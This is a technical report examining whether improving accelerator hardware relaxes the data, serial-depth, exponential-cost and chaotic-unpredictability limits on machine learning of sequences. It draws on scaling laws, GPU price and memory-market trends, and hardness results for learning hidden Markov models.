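# Whether Faster and Cheaper Hardware Removes the Limits on Learning Temporal Patterns

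## What is being limited, and what faster hardware could change

A temporal pattern is a regularity in the order of events, such as a drop in air pressure that precedes rain, a bearing that vibrates for a week before it fails, or a pronoun that stands for a name three sentences back. Sequences with such patterns have temporal structure, which means that earlier elements carry information about later ones. Machine learning systems learn this dependence from examples and use it, usually to predict what comes next in a series of sensor readings, a weather record, a text or a chain of actions. They run on accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that carry out thousands of arithmetic operations at once. Accelerators become faster and cheaper every year, and this will remove some of the obstacles to what these systems can learn but not others, depending on where the obstacle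 comes from.

### Learning a rule and applying it

How strongly the past bears on the future is a measurable property of data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, measured it in a collection of machine-written short stories and a collection of Wikipedia articles. They counted how often each pair of tokens (words or pieces of words) occurred n positions apart and compared this with the count expected by chance. In the stories, the strongest correlation shrank roughly as n^(−0.88), so doubling the distance weakened it by nearly half. Sampling noise shrinks as the text grows, but only with the square root of its length. Comparing the correlation with the noise gives the distance over which a model can use the past, and for the stories that distance grows about 3.7-fold with every tenfold increase in text. The experiments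 reached back only a few tens of tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the same law holds at industrial scale. Within the range they tested, the limit was the amount of data, so faster hardware would process the same text sooner without making more of its correlations detectable.

The dependence usually follows a rule, which a system must learn from examples and then apply to new sequences. These two jobs can require very different amounts of computation. Take a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among n hidden states and emits one of d visible symbols at each step. Applying a known model takes only about n² multiplications per observation, but learning one can take a great deal of computation. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) notes that on the order of n² + nd observations contain enough information to predict well.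 It then proves, assuming that a certain class of logical constraint problems is as hard as theorists conjecture, that for some of these models every efficient algorithm needs far more observations, with the number equal to d raised to a power that grows with log n divided by the permitted error. Weather is closer to the opposite case, since physicists have known the governing equations for more than a century and the heavy computation is in running them.

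### Three ways to process a sequence

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Throughput is how many operations a machine completes per second when many run at once. Latency is how long one step takes when the next must wait for its result. Putting more arithmetic units on a chip raises throughput but does not reduce latency, so the benefit depends on how much of a computation has to happen in order. Serial depth, the usual measure of this, is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. Context length, a property of the model rather than the machine, is the amount of past input the model can use for a single prediction.

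A recurrent neural network keeps a hidden state, a list of d numbers, and updates it once per element. Each new state depends on the previous state and the new input, so T elements take T updates in a row. Each update takes only about d² operations, so a single sequence leaves most of a modern GPU idle. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (Gonzalez, 2026) puts the number of cores in such a GPU at around 10,000. Engineers fill the idle cores by processing many sequences side by side until memory runs out, which happens sooner with longer sequences.

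Attention has no running state. It compares every position directly with every other and uses the results to take a weighted average over the positions. For a sequence of length T, this takes about T² comparisons, all of which can run at the same time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a whole network built this way. It estimates that an attention layer takes on the order of T²d operations and a recurrent layer Td², where d is the width of the state, so attention needs fewer operations when T is smaller than d. The experiments translated single sentences with a width of 512, so T was well below d. The smaller model trained in 12 hours on eight GPUs and scored 27.3 from English to German on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Google's recurrent system had scored 24.6 with about seven times the compute. Attention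 needs more operations than recurrence when T exceeds d, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the quadratic growth in computation as prohibitive for very long sequences. A transformer also still generates output one token at a time, each dependent on those before it, so latency again limits its speed.

A linear scan keeps the recurrence but restricts its form. The update must be linear in the state:

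h(t) = A(t) · h(t−1) + b(t)

Two such updates in succession are equivalent to one update of the same form, with A(2)A(1) in place of A and A(2)b(1) + b(2) in place of b. A machine can therefore merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on until one remains. Four updates need two rounds, and eight need three. A sequence of length T takes about log₂ T rounds, as *Advancing Regular Language Reasoning in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) works out with a small example; recovering every intermediate state takes a second pass of similar depth. The scan performs more arithmetic than the plain loop, but *PaPi* (2026) points out that many of the operations are independent, so a GPU can spread them over thousands of threads.

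| Design | Total work for T steps | Serial depth of one layer | With T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | proportional to T | T | a million steps in a row |
| Attention | proportional to T² | fixed | a trillion comparisons, nearly all at once |
| Linear scan | proportional to T | about log₂ T | about 20 rounds per sweep |

The gain depends on sequence length. Martin and Cundy (2017), in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length*, timed a scan against a loop on the same GPU, with a state of 32 numbers. At 16 steps the scan was about 17 times slower, because passing data between processors took more time than it saved. At 4,096 steps it was about three times faster, and at 65,536 steps about 42 times faster. Complete networks ran at most nine times faster, because the scan sped up only the recurrent part of their work.

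All of this depends on the updates being linear. Any two updates can be combined into one, but when they are non-linear, the combined update generally has no short description, so the machine has nothing compact to store and merge. Martin and Cundy stack linear layers with non-linear functions between them, which restores some of the capability lost by making the updates linear. The number of non-linear stages then equals the number of layers, however long the sequence is. This report later uses proofs about serial computation to examine whether that is enough for every task.

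Recurrent networks also had a training problem, separate from their speed. A network learns from gradients, numbers that measure how a small change in a weight, or in an earlier state, would alter the final error. To connect an error at step 100 with an input at step 1, the gradient passes back through every state in between and is multiplied by a factor at each one. If the typical factor is 0.9, the gradient shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size after a hundred steps. If it is 1.1, the gradient grows about 14,000-fold. Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi analysed this in 1994, and the shrinking case became known as the vanishing gradient problem. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which eased the problem with an internal cell that passes information along almost unchanged. *Attention mechanisms in neural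 networks* (2026) explains that attention lets gradients flow directly between distant positions, without the attenuation that intermediate states cause.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text with the same context length. The two predicted tokens early in the context equally well, but the LSTMs did worse on later tokens, where there is more past to use. Recurrence itself is at most part of the reason. Martin and Cundy modified an LSTM so that a scan could compute it, and trained it in about ten hours to report the sign of the first vector in a sequence of 1,048,576 and ignore the rest. The task was artificial, but the distance was far longer than earlier recurrent networks had managed.

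So a change of design made long dependencies trainable, and faster hardware would not have enlarged a gradient that had already vanished. Hardware did influence which design won, though. In *Transformer*, Google's August 2017 announcement of the new architecture, Uszkoreit (2017) still described recurrent networks as the core of the leading approaches to language. Within a few years transformers had replaced them, largely because, according to Gonzalez, transformers kept thousands of cores busy and recurrent networks did not.

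### What more compute buys

Once a design suits the hardware, researchers describe the return on further compute with a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts, C is compute, and A is a constant. L∞ is the level the loss can't go below, however much compute is used. The error above that level is reducible, and the exponent α sets how quickly it falls as compute grows. With α = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which cuts it by 11%. A thousand times the compute cuts it by 29%, and halving it takes about a million times the compute.

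The figure of 0.05 comes from Kaplan and colleagues, whose fit for language models holds across about eight orders of magnitude in compute. They fitted it without a floor, so the 11% cut applies to the whole loss. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving out the floor can understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with one, from the same training runs. It also finds that a single exponent describes its data poorly. The exponent is about 0.115 at small scale and about 0.032 at large scale, where tenfold compute cuts the loss by only 7%. I would treat 11% as a reasonable middle value for language models of this type, but I don't claim it holds for other data.

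Loss is also an average over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict. Sharan and colleagues point out that such an average gives too much credit for correctly guessing words like "the", so a small fall in loss can hide a large gain on the rarer tokens that depend on distant context.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how best to use additional compute, and their recommendation suited parallel chips. Nearly all of the extra compute should go into larger models and larger batches of examples processed simultaneously. The number of training steps, which must run one after another, should grow only as C^0.03, where C is compute, so a billionfold increase in compute would less than double it. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues revised the recommendation towards more data for a given model size.

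### The optimistic view and the doubt

The best-known argument for relying on better hardware is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" because computation keeps getting cheaper. In his account, researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, so they build what they know about the problem into their methods. This helps at first, but over a period only slightly longer than a research project, far more computation becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it outperforms theirs.

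His examples are chess, Go, computer vision and speech recognition, which is a temporal task. In a speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in the 1970s, some entrants relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods based on hidden Markov models used much more computation and beat them. Deep learning methods for speech recognition later used even less built-in knowledge and even more computation. The transformer's displacement of recurrent networks is arguably another example.

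DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, a blog post that reprints the essay, accepts the record and asks what range of problems it holds for. The question is fair because Sutton compares methods only with one another. His conclusion that general methods gain more from computation than hand-built ones does not imply that computation is enough to learn any given process. Chess and Go are also unusually favourable cases, because the rules are known exactly, nothing is hidden, and a program can generate as many practice games as it has time to play. A weather forecaster has only the history of one atmosphere to learn from. The essay also doesn't explain how the computation required grows with the size of a problem, and the value of a faster machine depends on that growth.

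### Four kinds of limit

If a machine becomes 1,000 times faster at the same price, the benefit depends on which of four limits was constraining it.

Limits on the amount of computation are the easiest for faster hardware to relax. If the work grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, as it does for a scan, a machine 1,000 times faster can handle a sequence 1,000 times longer in the same time. If the work grows with the square of the length, as it does for attention, the machine can handle a sequence about 31.6 times longer, the square root of 1,000. A context of 4,000 tokens could then grow to about 126,000, and another thousandfold improvement would multiply it by 31.6 again.

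Faster hardware shortens a chain of dependent steps only if it lowers the latency of each step. If a thousandfold gain comes from more arithmetic units working at once, a chain of a million dependent steps takes as long as it did before, though someone with a thousand separate chains to run gets the full speedup.

The computation needed for learning can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If each additional unit of size doubles the work, a machine 1,000 times faster can handle a problem only about 10 units larger, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Prediction from a table of recent history has this kind of growth. With ten possible symbols, a table covering the last ℓ observations needs 10^ℓ rows, so a machine 1,000 times faster extends it by three observations, provided that there is also 1,000 times more data to fill the rows. Faster hardware can still be enough when growth is exponential.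 The search tree in chess grows exponentially with the number of moves ahead, but massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 because looking a few moves further was enough. Exponential growth remains a barrier when the structure to be found is far beyond current reach and there is no shortcut to finding it.

The remaining limit is unpredictability, which has two sources. One is chance. If a process draws its next symbol at random, even a perfect model makes errors, and these errors form the floor L∞ in the scaling law. The other is sensitivity to the starting point, which can make a process unpredictable even when its rule is exact and contains no randomness.

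### The forecast horizon of an unstable process

Start two copies of a sensitive system from almost the same state, and the gap between them grows by a roughly constant factor per unit of time. The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average rate of that growth. An error that begins at e(0) becomes, after time t,

e(t) ≈ e(0) · e^(λt)

where the e in e^(λt) is the base of natural logarithms. If λ is positive, small errors grow and long-range prediction fails. If it is negative, they die away, and the system forgets where it started. Now let E be the largest error that still leaves a forecast useful. The forecast fails when e(0) · e^(λt) reaches E. Dividing by e(0) and taking logarithms gives λt = ln(E / e(0)), and so

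time to failure ≈ (1/λ) · ln(tolerated error / initial error)

The forecast horizon, the distance ahead that a prediction reaches, is hard to extend because it grows only with the logarithm of the starting measurement's accuracy. If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day. A forecast then lasts 13.3 days if the initial error is a hundredth of what the user can tolerate. Making the starting measurement ten times more accurate adds 6.6 days, and a further tenfold improvement adds another 6.6. Every two extra days require halving the initial error, so the accuracy needed grows exponentially with the horizon, as the amount of arithmetic does in the exponential case.

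A toy example shows the difference between the two. It starts with a number between 0 and 1, and each step doubles the number and drops the whole-number part. In binary, this shifts the digits one place to the left and discards the first. An observer who knows only the first 50 binary digits of the starting number therefore knows nothing about the number left after 50 steps. A machine 1,000 times faster would reach the fiftieth step sooner, but it would not supply the missing digits.

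The formula is an approximation because it assumes a perfect model and errors that remain small. In practice, models are imperfect and errors grow more slowly as they become large. λ is also an average, and some starting states are more predictable than others. Faster hardware can still help indirectly by running a more detailed model and combining more observations into a better estimate of the starting state. At best, both gains extend the horizon only logarithmically.

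The sign of λ also affects serial depth. Gonzalez describes a way to run non-linear recurrences in parallel. The method starts with a guess at the entire sequence of states, replaces the true update near that guess with a linear one, and solves the linear version with a scan. The solution becomes the next guess, and the process repeats until the guess stops changing. When λ is negative, the number of repetitions grows only with log T. When λ is positive, the guesses converge too slowly for the method to save time, and the machine has to compute the steps in order.

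## How fast accelerators have become cheaper and quicker

A thousandfold gain in speed at the same price takes about 17 years at the recent pace of improvement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI and its hardware, estimated in 2026 that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. This is growth in price-performance, the throughput a buyer gets per dollar of hardware. At 49% a year it doubles every 1.7 years, and with constant spending a tenfold gain takes

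ln 10 / ln 1.49 ≈ 5.8 years

The 90% interval on the growth rate runs from 36% to 66%, so the tenfold gain could take 4.5 to 7.5 years. If a language model's loss follows the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, 5.8 years of hardware improvement alone would cut the loss by about 11%.

### What a dollar of hardware buys

The estimate covers 24 accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter, Epoch AI added up the peak performance of every chip sold and divided it by what buyers spent, in constant 2025 dollars. A chip that sells in large numbers therefore affects the average more than a cheaper one that few customers buy. Performance here means operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. Halving the bits usually lets a chip do twice as many operations per second, and multiplying by the bits keeps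 that gain from counting as an improvement.

The average dollar bought about 0.56 trillion bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 and about 1.4 trillion by the last quarter of 2025, a 2.5-fold increase in eleven quarters, or roughly 40% a year. The 49% figure comes from a trend line through all twelve quarterly values. The two rates differ this much because the series is short and uneven. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The two Blackwell chips in the data, the GB200 and GB300, made up a fifth of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and almost four-fifths a year later.

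Existing chips hardly get cheaper. Epoch AI puts the price of the H100, the flagship of Nvidia's previous generation, at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Nearly all the improvement comes from new generations, so a buyer may see little change for eighteen months and then a large gain.

Performance per dollar also improved by an average of 49% a year over a longer period, though this comparison rests on just two chips. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, but it delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Each dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance as it did nine years earlier.

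Epoch AI's prices cover only the accelerator, not the server, network, building or electricity. The performance figures are peaks from specification sheets, which real workloads seldom reach. Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in these data, but Epoch AI counts Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia. According to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), Nvidia keeps 75% of its sales revenue after production costs. At that margin, a chip that sells for $40,000 costs about $10,000 to make. If competition cut the margin to 50%, the same chip would sell for about $20,000, and its price-performance would double with no change in the hardware.

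Earlier estimates of the rate of improvement were lower. In 2022 Epoch AI analysed 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, which is about 33% a year, or tenfold in 8.2 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for 26 GPU models common in machine learning research and 2.95 years for the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month.

It is unclear whether progress has accelerated since then. The 2022 analysis counted 32-bit operations and gave every model equal weight, regardless of sales. Its 95% interval for machine learning GPUs ran from 1.54 to 3.13 years, which includes the newer figure of 1.7 years.

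### Rents and memory prices

Many developers rent accelerators by the hour, and in 2026 rents went up. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, surveys more than 100 cloud providers, buyers and sellers every month. The price history published with its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts a typical one-year H100 contract at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), also from SemiAnalysis, reports a rise from $1.70 to $2.35 between October 2025 and March 2026, almost 40% in five months. A customer with a fixed budget could therefore rent 28% fewer hours in March than in October. Chip progress at 49% a year would take about ten months to make up that loss.

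SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand from AI agents and image and video generation, and to a shortage of memory chips. The shortage made new servers more expensive, and some operators postponed or dropped planned installations. SemiAnalysis has an interest in this market because it arranges rentals and sells pricing data, but other evidence also shows rental prices rising. *Nebius-Aktie springt hoch* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand H100 rate from $2.95 to $3.85 an hour in May 2026. *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports a rate of $4.50 from 1 October.

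The size of the increase across the whole market is harder to establish. Two press accounts of the same data, from the price tracker Ornn, give different numbers. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents since January have risen 160% for the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, and 35% for the H100. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, gives increases of 143% and 54%. It also reports that H100 rents fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter, when SemiAnalysis recorded rising contract prices. Short-term rents may have fallen while one-year rents rose.

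Rental price levels vary as much as price trends. For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares the $2.74 transaction price with a median advertised rate of $3.53. S&P Global Energy has since launched daily price assessments for four Nvidia models, saying that differences between providers and contracts make costs hard to compare. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200, a Blackwell chip, at $9.52 an hour on 28 November.

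Renters also gain less than buyers from a new generation of accelerators while supply is short. At Nebius's October rates, a B200 costs $8.50 an hour, 1.9 times as much as an H100. Nvidia rates the B200's 8-bit throughput at about 2.3 times the H100's, so a renter who switches gets around 20% more throughput per dollar. In Epoch AI's purchase data, the corresponding advantage for the closely related GB200 is 76%.

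Buyers will probably pay more in 2027 too, mainly because of memory. An AI chip uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor, and the server around it holds a lot of ordinary memory. In August 2026 Bloomberg reported, in the article that Fortune carried, that server makers had told large customers to expect price increases of more than 15% in many cases on systems with Nvidia chips that ship from early 2027. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. A 15% increase cancels about four months of progress at 49% a year. Nvidia is absorbing part of the cost, and Dagens PS's *Nvidia varnar* (2026) reports that the company expects its margin to fall from 75% to about 71 or 72%.

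The price of HBM could more than double in 2027. The market research firm TrendForce explains in *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) that HBM makers set prices once a year, so increases elsewhere in the memory market reach HBM late. On 29 September, TrendForce forecast that the average HBM price would rise 121% in 2027, according to The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026). A month earlier, TrendForce (2026) had reported analysts' forecasts of more than 50% and a forecast of about 79% from the bank UBS. Because the forecasts changed so much in a month, the exact figure deserves little confidence.

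TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total capital spending grows by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. These estimates imply that spending on memory will more than double in 2027 and that spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, will fall by about 9%.

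The shortage may also change the chips. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that Nvidia was considering several memory options for its forthcoming Rubin Ultra, including stacks of 8 layers instead of the 12 in the original design. A chip with less memory holds a smaller model or a shorter context. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) reports that Micron, one of the three main manufacturers, expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. Shortages of this kind end when new factories open, so a few years of high prices would delay the long-run trend but would not show that it had stopped.

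### Throughput, memory bandwidth and latency

Price-performance measures only throughput. A computation's speed may instead be limited by memory bandwidth, if it is waiting for data, or by latency, if it is waiting for the result of the previous step. Epoch AI estimates that the total HBM bandwidth shipped with AI chips grew by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year, but that total depends on the number of chips sold as well as the bandwidth of each. The table below therefore compares single chips. Its throughput figure comes from Epoch AI, and the bandwidth and clock speeds come from published chip specifications.

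| Measure | P100 (2016) | GB300 (2025) | Growth | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput, adjusted for bits per number | 1 (baseline) | about 200 | 200-fold | 80% |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.73 terabytes per second | 8 terabytes per second | 11-fold | 30% |
| Top clock speed | about 1.5 gigahertz | about 2 gigahertz | 1.3-fold | 3% |

Clock speed is the number of basic cycles a chip completes per second, and it limits how soon one operation can follow another. Throughput grew far faster than clock speed because designers enabled chips to do more at once by adding arithmetic units, special circuits for multiplying matrices and, in Blackwell, a second piece of silicon in the same package. Between the P100 and the GB300, throughput grew about 18 times more than bandwidth, so a program needs to do far more arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches to keep the newer chip busy.

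Processor clock speeds rose 46% a year from 1993, when Intel's first Pentium ran at 60 megahertz, to 2004, when a Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz. Each generation of smaller transistors worked at a lower voltage, so engineers could raise the clock speed without overheating the chip. Voltages nearly stopped falling in the mid-2000s, and two decades later the fastest desktop processors run at only about 6 gigahertz. Programs that must run one step at a time became much faster every year in the 1990s, but they now gain little from a new chip.

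Both bandwidth and latency limit text generation, because the model produces tokens one at a time and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each one. A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each occupies 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can read all the weights about 48 times a second, which limits a single user to about 48 tokens a second. A GB300 raises this limit to about 114. The limit is higher still for the many large models that activate only some of their weights for each token.

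Operators can process many users' requests together, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. This lowers the cost per token but doesn't speed up any one answer. Splitting a model across several chips does speed up each answer, because the chips read their shares of the weights at the same time. The benefit shrinks as the chips spend more time passing results to one another.

Some companies avoid external memory altogether. Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory on the wafer and a stated bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second, more than 2,000 times that of a GB300. In August 2024 the company announced that it ran a 70-billion-weight Llama model from Meta at 450 tokens a second. In October 2024 it announced 2,100 tokens a second on the same hardware. Part of the increase came from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts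 several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass.

A rate of 2,100 tokens a second is less than 20 times the ceiling for one GB300, though the bandwidth advantage is much larger than that. The layers still have to run in order, and a model of this size needs several wafers, which have to exchange data. Memory on the processor also takes up a lot of silicon. The first chip from Groq, another company that builds for low latency, holds only 230 megabytes, so the 70-gigabyte model above would need about 300 of them.

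Moving the weights onto the processor is a large improvement, but a designer can make it only once, so it doesn't imply a yearly rate. Epoch AI's price-performance series also leaves out Cerebras and Groq, so the 49% a year describes hardware built mainly for throughput.

### Where the growth of training compute comes from

The compute that developers use to train the largest models has grown much faster than price-performance, at about 5 times a year since 2020 on a common estimate. Cheaper chips explain only part of this:

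5 ≈ 1.49 × 3.4

The factor of 3.4 comes from larger spending and longer training runs, and it includes any change in how much of a chip's peak performance developers use. Because the factors multiply, the fairest way to compare their contributions is by their logarithms, which puts hardware's share of the growth at about a quarter. If training compute grew by a factor of only 4 a year, the 3.4 would fall to 2.7 and hardware's share would be a little under 30%.

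Epoch AI's sales data show that industry-wide quarterly spending on the 24 chips rose from about $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, a factor of 16. Performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5 over the same period. Buyers therefore acquired about 40 times as much peak performance per quarter, mostly because they spent more.

Neither budgets nor training runs can grow like this for long. If spending grew 3.4 times a year, it would rise more than a thousandfold in six years, while price-performance would rise elevenfold. TrendForce forecasts that cloud companies' spending will grow more slowly than that, by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, although a company can still give a growing share of its chips to a single model. Run length is limited too, because a run that lasts for years will be overtaken by one that starts later on better chips. If spending and run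 length stopped growing, training compute would grow tenfold every 5.8 years instead of every 17 months.

### Why a fixed score became cheaper faster than chips did

The price of using a language model at a given level of ability has fallen much faster than the price of computation. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) multiplied archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model needed to complete a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, and fitted a trend in the cost of reaching a given score. Their main analysis included only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

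On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5). On competition mathematics problems modelled on the American AIME exam, it fell by a factor of 11.7 a year (90% interval 5.3 to 25.9). Gundlach and colleagues summarise the range as 5 to 10 times a year, though the uncertainty is large. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the estimate was 4.7, but it came from only 13 data points and its interval includes the possibility that the cost did not fall.

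To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone may run. Competition between hosts should keep the price of these models close to the cost of the computation, so a faster price drop among other models probably reflects shrinking profit margins. They then divided out the fall in hardware costs, which they took to be 30% a year, and attributed the rest to better algorithms. The factors below come from their estimates and multiply to the total, apart from rounding.

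| Yearly fall in the cost of a fixed score | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Extra fall once closed models are included | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Remainder, attributed to algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The hardware figure from Gundlach and colleagues needs a small correction. They took it from Robi Rahman's earlier Epoch AI analysis, which gives a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar in its title. That lowers costs by 23% a year, a factor of 1.3, but they used 1.4. Epoch AI's newer estimate is 1.49. With any of these values, the remainder for the science questions is between 3.1 and 3.5, so their conclusion that algorithms mattered more than chips still holds.

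The remainder includes more than algorithms in the narrow sense. Training a small model on the outputs of a large one can preserve much of the larger model's ability at a lower running cost. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Better serving software gets more out of the same chip. Developers can also tune a model to a type of test, which makes the price of reaching a given score fall faster than the price of the underlying ability.

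The choice of models matters even more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, not only those that improved on score or cost, the fall in price on the science questions shrank to 1.2-fold a year, with an interval that includes a rise. They suggest that developers of the other models had different goals, such as speed or skills these tests don't measure. The fall also depends on the level of performance. Among all models, the price of scoring in the highest range on the science questions fell 31-fold a year, while the price of scoring in the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold, which isn't much more than the chips alone would give.

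Despite these savings, the cost of running the top-scoring model on the three benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because newer models were larger and wrote more intermediate reasoning before answering. On the science questions, progress was about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant. They also used the cheapest provider's prices, so their trend does not measure how quickly an answer arrives. A user who pays for ten times as many tokens also waits about ten times as long, unless each token comes faster.

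## Proofs about the data and computation needed to learn sequences

How much more a system could learn with a thousandfold gain in hardware depends on how quickly the data and computation it needs grow as the pattern gets harder. Theorists have worked this out for some kinds of sequence. They found that a predictor needs surprisingly little memory to do well on average, but learning how to use that memory can take more data and computation than any foreseeable hardware could handle.

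### How much of the past a predictor needs

Let I be the mutual information between the past and future of a process, meaning the number of bits that knowledge of the whole past saves in describing the future. Measure a predictor's error as the extra bits per symbol it needs compared with an ideal predictor, which knows the process exactly and sees its entire history. Sharan and colleagues proved that the best predictor restricted to the last ℓ observations has an average error of at most I/ℓ. A window of

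ℓ = I / ε

observations is therefore enough to keep the average error down to ε.

If a short-memory predictor does badly at a step where the ideal predictor does well, the difference must come from something in the distant past. The symbol that appears at that step then carries information about that past, and the predictor can use it while the symbol remains in its window. The past contains only I bits of information about the future, so over ℓ consecutive steps the expected extra loss from a short memory totals at most I, or an average of at most I/ℓ per step.

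In a hidden Markov model with n states, the past affects the future only through the current state. Naming one of n states takes at most log₂ n bits, so I is at most log₂ n, however far apart the related events are. For example, a process that repeats the same list of 1,024 random-looking bits forever has dependencies that never fade, but a predictor that knows the list can find its place from the last 20 or so bits.

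Some processes do need a window about as long as the formula gives. Suppose a source emits 100 random bits, repeats the first 10 of them, and starts again with new random bits. A predictor that can't look back 100 steps has to guess the repeated bits. This adds an error of one bit on 10 of every 110 steps, or about 0.09 bits per step on average. If I is 10 bits, the formula gives a window of 110 steps for that error, close to the 100 the predictor needs.

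### What a longer window costs

The simplest such predictor is a table that counts how often each symbol followed each window of ℓ symbols. With d possible symbols, the table has d^ℓ rows to fill.

For example, a hidden Markov model with 1,024 states and 4 symbols has an I of at most 10 bits. Ignoring constant factors, an error of 0.5 bits per symbol then requires a window of 20 symbols and a table of 4²⁰ contexts, or about 10¹². Halving the error to 0.25 bits doubles the window to 40 and raises the number of contexts to about 10²⁴. An error of 0.25 bits is still fairly large, because a choice among four symbols carries at most 2 bits.

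The second table is 2⁴⁰ times as large as the first. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, so the 40 doublings needed would take about 68 years at constant spending. The data would be harder to get than the chips. A sensor that takes 1,000 readings a second needs about 32 years to produce 10¹² readings and 32 trillion years to produce 10²⁴.

The underlying model has only about a million parameters, made up of 1,024² transition probabilities and 4,096 symbol probabilities. On the order of a million observations could in principle be enough to learn it, so the table method looks very wasteful. A cleverer algorithm might avoid this waste.

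### A rule that is easy to apply and hard to learn

Sharan and colleagues proved that, for some families of hidden Markov models, no efficient algorithm can do much better than the table, assuming that certain well-studied problems are as hard as most theorists believe. When the number of symbols is small, the relevant problem is learning parity with noise.

The learner receives examples, each made of k random bits and a label. A secret subset of the k positions determines the label, which is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. If the secret positions are the first, third and fourth, the string 10110 has three ones there, so its label is 1. Some of the labels, say 5%, are then flipped at random. The learner has to find the secret positions or at least predict the labels better than chance.

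The secret would be easy to find without the flipped labels, because each example is a linear equation and slightly more than k of them usually determine the secret. With flipped labels, the equations contradict one another. *Algorithmic Polarization for Hidden Markov Models* (2018) explains that a number of examples proportional to k still contains enough information to identify the secret, but that no known polynomial-time algorithm finds it. The work of a polynomial-time algorithm grows as a fixed power of k, whereas the work of exhaustive search doubles with each extra bit. A nearly correct guess doesn't help the search, because a guess that is wrong about one position agrees with the labels half the time, just as often as one that is wrong about fifty.

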